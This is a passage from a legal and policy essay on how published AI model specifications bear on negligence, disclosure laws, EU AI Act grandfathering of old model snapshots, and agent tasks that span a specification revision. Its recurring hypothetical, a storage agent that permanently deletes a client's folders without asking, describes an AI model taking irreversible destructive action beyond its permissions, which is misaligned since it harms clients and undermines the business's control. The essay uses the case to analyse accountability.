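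In negligence law, following common practice does not always excuse a defendant. In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in The T.J. Hooper (1932) a federal appeal court held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is often a fair measure of care, but wrote that a whole trade may lag behind, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

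If an entire industry can't set its own standard of care, one company can't do so by publishing a document. In American courts, whether a company followed its internal rules can generally be evidence of how careful it was, but it isn't conclusive. A developer that met its own specification could therefore still be negligent, and one that fell short of an unusually demanding specification might not be.

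The abandoned confirmation rule would also be some evidence that the developer had recognised the danger of deletion and could build the safeguard. The rules that keep later repairs out of evidence would not exclude it, since the developer adopted the confirmation rule before the loss. But the developer could have had good reason to replace confirmation with automatic backups if, for example, employees had been approving every request without reading it.

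The comparison with the tugs has limits. A radio was cheap and clearly useful, whereas experts can disagree about how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress. There is also less common practice to compare against. In February 2025 The Verge observed that other AI companies probably had similar guidelines internally but seldom made them public. The client would also have to show that the missing confirmation rule would have saved the files, which it would not have done if the model had never learned to follow it.

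### The risk of discouraging publication

The objection to reviewing revisions is that it punishes openness. The parents could build their history of OpenAI's guidance largely because OpenAI had published it. They would have had much less to quote from a competitor that kept its guidance private. If every relaxation of a published rule is used as evidence against the developer, developers may publish vaguer rules or none, and may keep bad rules because removing them looks incriminating.

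That would be a loss. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the first Spec because it helped outsiders tell intended behaviour from side effects of training. Without the published text, nobody outside OpenAI could ask whether ChatGPT had followed its guidance in the Raine case.

The objection is strong against treating a relaxation as fault in itself, but weaker against asking whether the developer had good reasons for it. Secrecy also protects a developer less than it might hope, since a court can order it to hand over internal guidelines. A developer that recorded its reasons and test results when it changed a rule will then be better placed than one that has to reconstruct them years later. Outside court, secrecy does protect a developer, because customers and journalists can't demand internal documents, and a developer that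 publishes nothing avoids their questions. Requiring disclosure from every large developer would remove that advantage.

### Duties to disclose and justify changes

California has such a duty for safety frameworks. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

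The law does not extend this duty to model specifications. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition does not cover guidance on how a chatbot should talk to one person about self-harm, or a storage agent's rule on deleting a client's files. OpenAI could make the February 2025 changes again today without having to explain them under California's SB 53.

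Since January 2026, a second California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to publish details of it. A developer whose product the law covers can't remove this requirement by editing its own specification. But the law doesn't require the operator to give reasons for revising the protocol.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must log each change to their safety framework, with a version number, the date, and how and why they made the change. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The report must include or link to the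 model's specification, covering the model's principles, how it ranks instructions and which topics it should refuse. When developers update the report, they must also record what changed and why.

So the code covers model specifications only as part of a report about large-scale risk. A developer must update the report when its case for accepting those risks no longer holds, and at least every six months for the most capable models. It could therefore relax its self-harm guidance without having to explain the change immediately. The explanation would go to the regulator. Developers have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a family in the Raines' position might never see the reasons without going to court.

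## Can an old version go on governing after a new one is published?

Suppose another business deployed the same storage agent in May and is still running it in September. On 10 September, ten weeks after version C made confirmation compulsory, the agent deletes a client's folder without asking. Applying version C isn't retroactive, because the rule came before the deletion. But the agent runs on a model snapshot that finished training before version B or C existed, so the business may argue that the version current in May should govern the agent until the agent is replaced.

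A long task raises the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent can start the task under one version and finish it under the next, so some steps come after a revision that nobody considered when assigning the task. OpenAI's notes don't settle either question, so a reviewer has to borrow from other fields.

### Grandfathering

Letting something that already exists continue under an old rule is usually called grandfathering. The word comes from voting laws that several southern US states passed around 1900. These laws introduced literacy tests but exempted men who could have voted in the 1860s, and their descendants. Hardly any Black men in those states could vote at the cut-off dates, so the exemption mostly spared white voters. The Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's version in 1915.

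Zoning law uses the same idea, with conditions. When an American city rezones a street as residential, a garage already operating there may usually stay, and its owner may make ordinary repairs. The owner generally loses this protection by enlarging the garage, substantially altering it or abandoning it for a set period. Some cities also set an end date. In 1954 a California appeal court upheld a Los Angeles ordinance that gave a plumbing business five years to leave a residential zone.

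The conditions follow from the reason for the protection. The owner spent money on the garage while the city allowed it, and closing it overnight would destroy that investment. The owner hasn't yet spent anything on an extension, so forbidding one would do the owner much less harm.

### Existing systems under the EU's AI Act

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act sets out how the Act treats AI that was on the market before its rules applied. It concerns companies' legal duties, such as documentation and risk management, and is only an analogy for model specifications. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed some of its terms. The amended text, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, gives these results:

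| Already on the EU market | Before | Protection lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | A significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | A significant change in design |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video (duty to mark their output only) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

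The Omnibus did not change the deadline for general-purpose models, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms, but it did change which high-risk systems are protected. The original *Article 111* protected only systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that cut-off by 16 months for listed uses and 24 months for regulated products, so a hiring tool launched in October 2026, which would have been a new system under the original text, now qualifies for protection. The official text on EUR-Lex attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. That is a reason to postpone the duties, but not obviously a reason to exempt more systems once the duties apply.

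The website humanxai (2026) reports that critics see an incentive to launch before the cut-off, and adds that a hiring tool might stay outside the Act indefinitely. The Act's text supports this reading for private employers, because their protection has no end date. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also explains what counts as an existing system. Once a provider has lawfully put one unit on the market, it can go on selling others of the same "type and model" while the design stays unchanged. Zoning protects only the garage already standing, whereas a zoning rule like this one would also allow identical garages on other streets. A customer who first buys the system in 2030 has not relied on the old rules. The European Commission's *Recital 177*, part of the Act's explanation, justifies the exemption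 by citing legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. Only the first two clearly cover sales to new customers.

The Act's list of prohibited practices applies to all existing high-risk systems. For example, the Omnibus added a ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to both old and new systems from 2 December 2026.

### Changes that should end the protection

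Recital 177 equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification". The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A new operating system or software architecture can qualify, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*. It is still hard to tell which changes qualify, and in June 2026 CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* noted that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this.

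The European Commission applies a different test to general-purpose models. Its guidelines (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute, and then only for the modification. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) infers that a company which significantly changes an old model after 2 August 2025 must follow the new rules for the modified model immediately. The original provider can keep fine-tuning the same model and still wait until August 2027 to comply.

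That would be a poor rule for specifications. Retraining is a developer's best chance to teach a model the current version, so retraining should end the protection even if the model keeps its name.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that no objective line separates a modified model from a new one. They propose scoring the original and the modified model on several capabilities and adding up the sizes of the differences. If the scores go from 4, 3, 5 and 4 to 4, 3, 6 and 3, the distance is 2. Distances add up when successive updates push the scores in the same direction, so a developer couldn't avoid a threshold by splitting a large change into small ones, as long as each version is compared with the original.

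However, capability scores can miss the change that matters to a reviewer. Fine-tuning might cut the share of deletions an agent makes without asking from 60% to 10% and leave every capability score unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave this for later work. For a rule on deletion, a developer would do better to run the old and new agents through the same deletion scenarios and compare what they do.

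The study also separates the model from the system around it. Fine-tuning alters the model, whereas better prompts and new tools do not, although they can change what the whole system does. An agent's conduct depends on both, so a test that looked only at the weights would let a business expand an old agent's powers indefinitely. The following answers adapt the zoning conditions to a deployed agent:

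| Change | Should it end the protection? |
|---|---|
| The developer serves the same weights faster | No, if the answers stay the same |
| The business tells the agent to ask before deleting | No |
| The business tells the agent to cut costs more aggressively | Yes, for rules on the risks this raises |
| The business gives the agent a new deletion tool | Yes, for rules on deletion |
| The developer or the business fine-tunes the model | Yes, unless tests show no effect on the conduct at issue |
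| The business stops using the agent, then revives it months later | Yes |

If every new system prompt ended the protection, a business would have a reason not to add a safety instruction. The second answer avoids this problem. Zoning rules allow repairs for a similar reason.

A setting can alter how a model works through a problem while the weights stay fixed. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated that the weights were unchanged, according to its *Changelog*. A few weeks earlier, it had accidentally shortened the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, which it restored on 4 February. A business shouldn't lose its protection because of the developer's mistake, but a reviewer would need to know about the mistake to explain what the agent did.

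### GPT-4o after its withdrawal from ChatGPT

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but announced no change to the API, and its changelog lists no removal of the model up to 7 August. On 18 August, the new Model Spec dropped its outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models such as GPT-4o. A business still running an agent on GPT-4o through the API after that date would be using a model whose developer had deleted guidance written for models of that kind.

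Grandfathering usually exempts existing things from new requirements, but this revision removed guidance. Suppose the deleted passages included the advice to show the working of a hard calculation, and in September a GPT-4o agent gives a client a wrong total without showing any. A reviewer applying the December 2025 text could point to the step the agent skipped, while one applying the August text could criticise only the wrong total. The older advice remains the better guide to how a model like GPT-4o should work.

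The sensible solution is to keep the deleted guidance in force for the models that need it and otherwise apply the current text to them. The US Sentencing Guidelines forbid judges to mix editions in this way, but a developer could publish the combination in advance, as an annex for older snapshots.

A business can claim this kind of continuity only if it chose a fixed snapshot. The API also offers "chat-latest", which OpenAI regularly switches to a newer model, as it did on 24 June and 6 August 2026. OpenAI recommends a different model for production use. A business that uses "chat-latest" in production anyway has accepted changing behaviour, and can hardly ask for an old version of the rules because it relied on stability.

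### The case for and against protecting old snapshots

Retraining takes time, and a business that has tested an agent and built procedures around it has reason to want the same behaviour next month. A new model can also be worse than the one it replaces. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a new snapshot of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had found that its filters were flagging more output. If developers had to change models immediately after every revision of a specification, they would release more snapshots in a hurry. The Commission makes a comparable allowance for general-purpose models from before August 2025. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), providers need not retrain these models where this isn't feasible, but must disclose and justify the gaps.

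Unlike the neighbours of a garage on a residential street, people affected by an old snapshot usually can't tell that they are dealing with one. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask, but a client whose archive sits with a business may never talk to the agent. Two clients could lose identical folders on the same day and receive different verdicts because their suppliers used different snapshots.

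Exempting an old snapshot from the new version also preserves known hazards. The developer wrote version C because an agent had destroyed a client's files, and the business wants to exempt the snapshot most likely to do it again. An exemption without an end date would also reward a developer for releasing a model just before publishing a stricter specification and then keeping that model in service.

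Treating the model and the deployment separately resolves much of the conflict. The difficulty of retraining is a reason to give the developer time to change the model, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent unsupervised in the meantime, because the business can set the agent's permissions to require an employee's approval for each deletion without retraining the model. On 10 September a reviewer could accept that ten weeks was too short for retraining and still fault the business for leaving the deletion permission open. A rule about how a model should talk to a distressed person is harder to enforce from outside the model, so the argument for a longer transition is stronger, although waiting may also be more dangerous.

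### A task that spans a revision

Now suppose an agent starts clearing out a client's archive on 30 May, under version A, and finishes on 3 June. The developer publishes version B, with its preference for reversible actions, on 1 June. A safer option was available at each deletion. The reviewer could use the version in force at the start, the version in force at each step, or the version in force at the last irreversible step:

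| Step | Version at the start | Version at each step | Version at the last irreversible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May: plans the deletions | A: no breach | A: no breach | B: no breach |
| 31 May: permanently deletes folder 1 | A: no breach | A: no breach | B: poor judgement |
| 2 June: moves folder 2 to a recycle bin | A: no breach | B: no breach | B: no breach |
| 3 June: empties the bin | A: no breach | B: poor judgement | B: poor judgement |

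Applying the version in force when the task starts is the simplest approach. The business knows which text will apply before it gives the order, and it needs to log the version only once. This works tolerably for a five-day job. But if the order were "keep storage costs down", the task might never end, and version A could govern the agent for years. Counting each scheduled run as a new task would limit the problem. The approach is also much harder to justify if the model changes partway through. For example, when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models.

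A reviewer can judge each step by the version then in force if the log records the version at every step. This follows the published dates and is fair to a client who read version B on 1 June and expected it to count two days later. But an earlier, permitted step may have removed the good options. An agent moving an accounting system to a new provider might have dismantled half the old one by 31 May, and stopping on 1 June could leave the client with two systems that don't work. In a similar situation, many American states let a builder finish after a zoning change if the builder has already done substantial work under a valid permit. The reviewer should judge the agent's later steps by the options it still had. That allowance would not excuse emptying the recycle bin, because leaving folder 2 there for another week would have harmed nobody.

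For tasks with several irreversible steps, the better default is to judge each step by the version in force when the agent took it. Judging the whole task by the version in force at the last irreversible step makes the agent, or the business supervising it, check the rules just before that step, and it gives a reasonable result for folder 2. But it also counts the deletion of folder 1 as a violation of a text that appeared the next day, which is retroactive application again. This approach suits a task with one decisive moment, such as a single payment after several days of preparation, where it gives the same result for that moment as judging each step.

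### Acts that continue across a change of rule

Criminal law distinguishes finished acts from continuing ones. In Samuels v. McCurdy (1925), a Georgia man had lawfully bought liquor before the state banned possessing it. The US Supreme Court held that seizing the liquor did not violate the ban on ex post facto laws, because the state was penalising him for keeping it after the law changed, not for buying it.

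An agent's act can continue in the same way. Suppose the agent opens a public link to a client's files on 31 May, and version B also forbids such links. Opening the link breaks no rule, but leaving it open on 2 June does. A deletion, by contrast, is complete once the files are gone, even though the client's loss continues.

Courts are cautious about calling an offence continuing, partly because doing so can extend the time limit for prosecution. In Toussie v. United States (1970), the Supreme Court refused to treat a man's failure to register for the draft as a continuing offence, although he had remained unregistered for years. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office has five years to penalise an infringement by the companies it supervises. If the infringement is continuing or repeated, the five years start only when it stops. A reviewer who treated an act as continuing for as long as its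 consequences lasted could apply new rules to almost any old act.

When conduct falls on both sides of a change, whoever judges it also has to separate the evidence from before the change from the evidence after it. American prosecutors charged Glenn Marcus with forced labour and sex trafficking between January 1999 and October 2001, but the law they used took effect only in October 2000. The trial judge did not tell the jury that it couldn't convict him solely on conduct from before that date. In 2010 the Supreme Court declined to overturn the verdict automatically and sent the case back for an appeal court to consider whether the omission had probably affected the result. A reviewer who gives a single verdict on the task of 30 May to 3 June can avoid this problem by naming the steps that support the verdict.

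### Notice periods and transition clauses

Advance notice would resolve the question for most short tasks. Anthropic announced its latest usage policy 35 days before it took effect. If the developer had given the same notice for version B, the business would have known by 27 April that a job starting on 30 May would still be running when the new rule took effect, and could have told the agent not to empty the recycle bin.

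OpenAI already gives notice when it withdraws a model. It allowed 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT. In July 2026, it gave users of Codex, its coding agent, a month to move custom agents and scheduled tasks off GPT-5.4, which stayed available through the API. OpenAI could also give notice before a new duty in the Model Spec takes effect. But the old conduct would remain permissible during the notice period, so a rule against an urgent danger should take effect at once.

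A notice period alone doesn't decide how long an old snapshot keeps its protection, so the developer would need to write that into the new version. For version C, published on 1 July, an invented transition clause might read:

> Version C applies from 1 August. Until 1 November, version B's rule on deletion still applies to model snapshots released before 1 July, in deployments that existed on that date. From 1 August, businesses using these snapshots must require an employee's approval before any permanent deletion. The extension ends early if anyone fine-tunes the snapshot or gives the agent new powers to delete. Tasks running on 1 August follow version C from their next step, unless stopping would cause a greater loss.

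The sentence about employee approval binds the business, so the developer would also have to put it in its usage policy or contract. Under this clause, a reviewer of the 10 September deletion would judge the agent by version B. The agent may well have ignored that version's preference for reversible actions. The reviewer would also find the business in breach for not requiring approval. The business would have to prove that its deployment existed on 1 July, which it could do with a timestamped log. The client would still not know which snapshot was handling its files unless the clause also required the business to disclose it.
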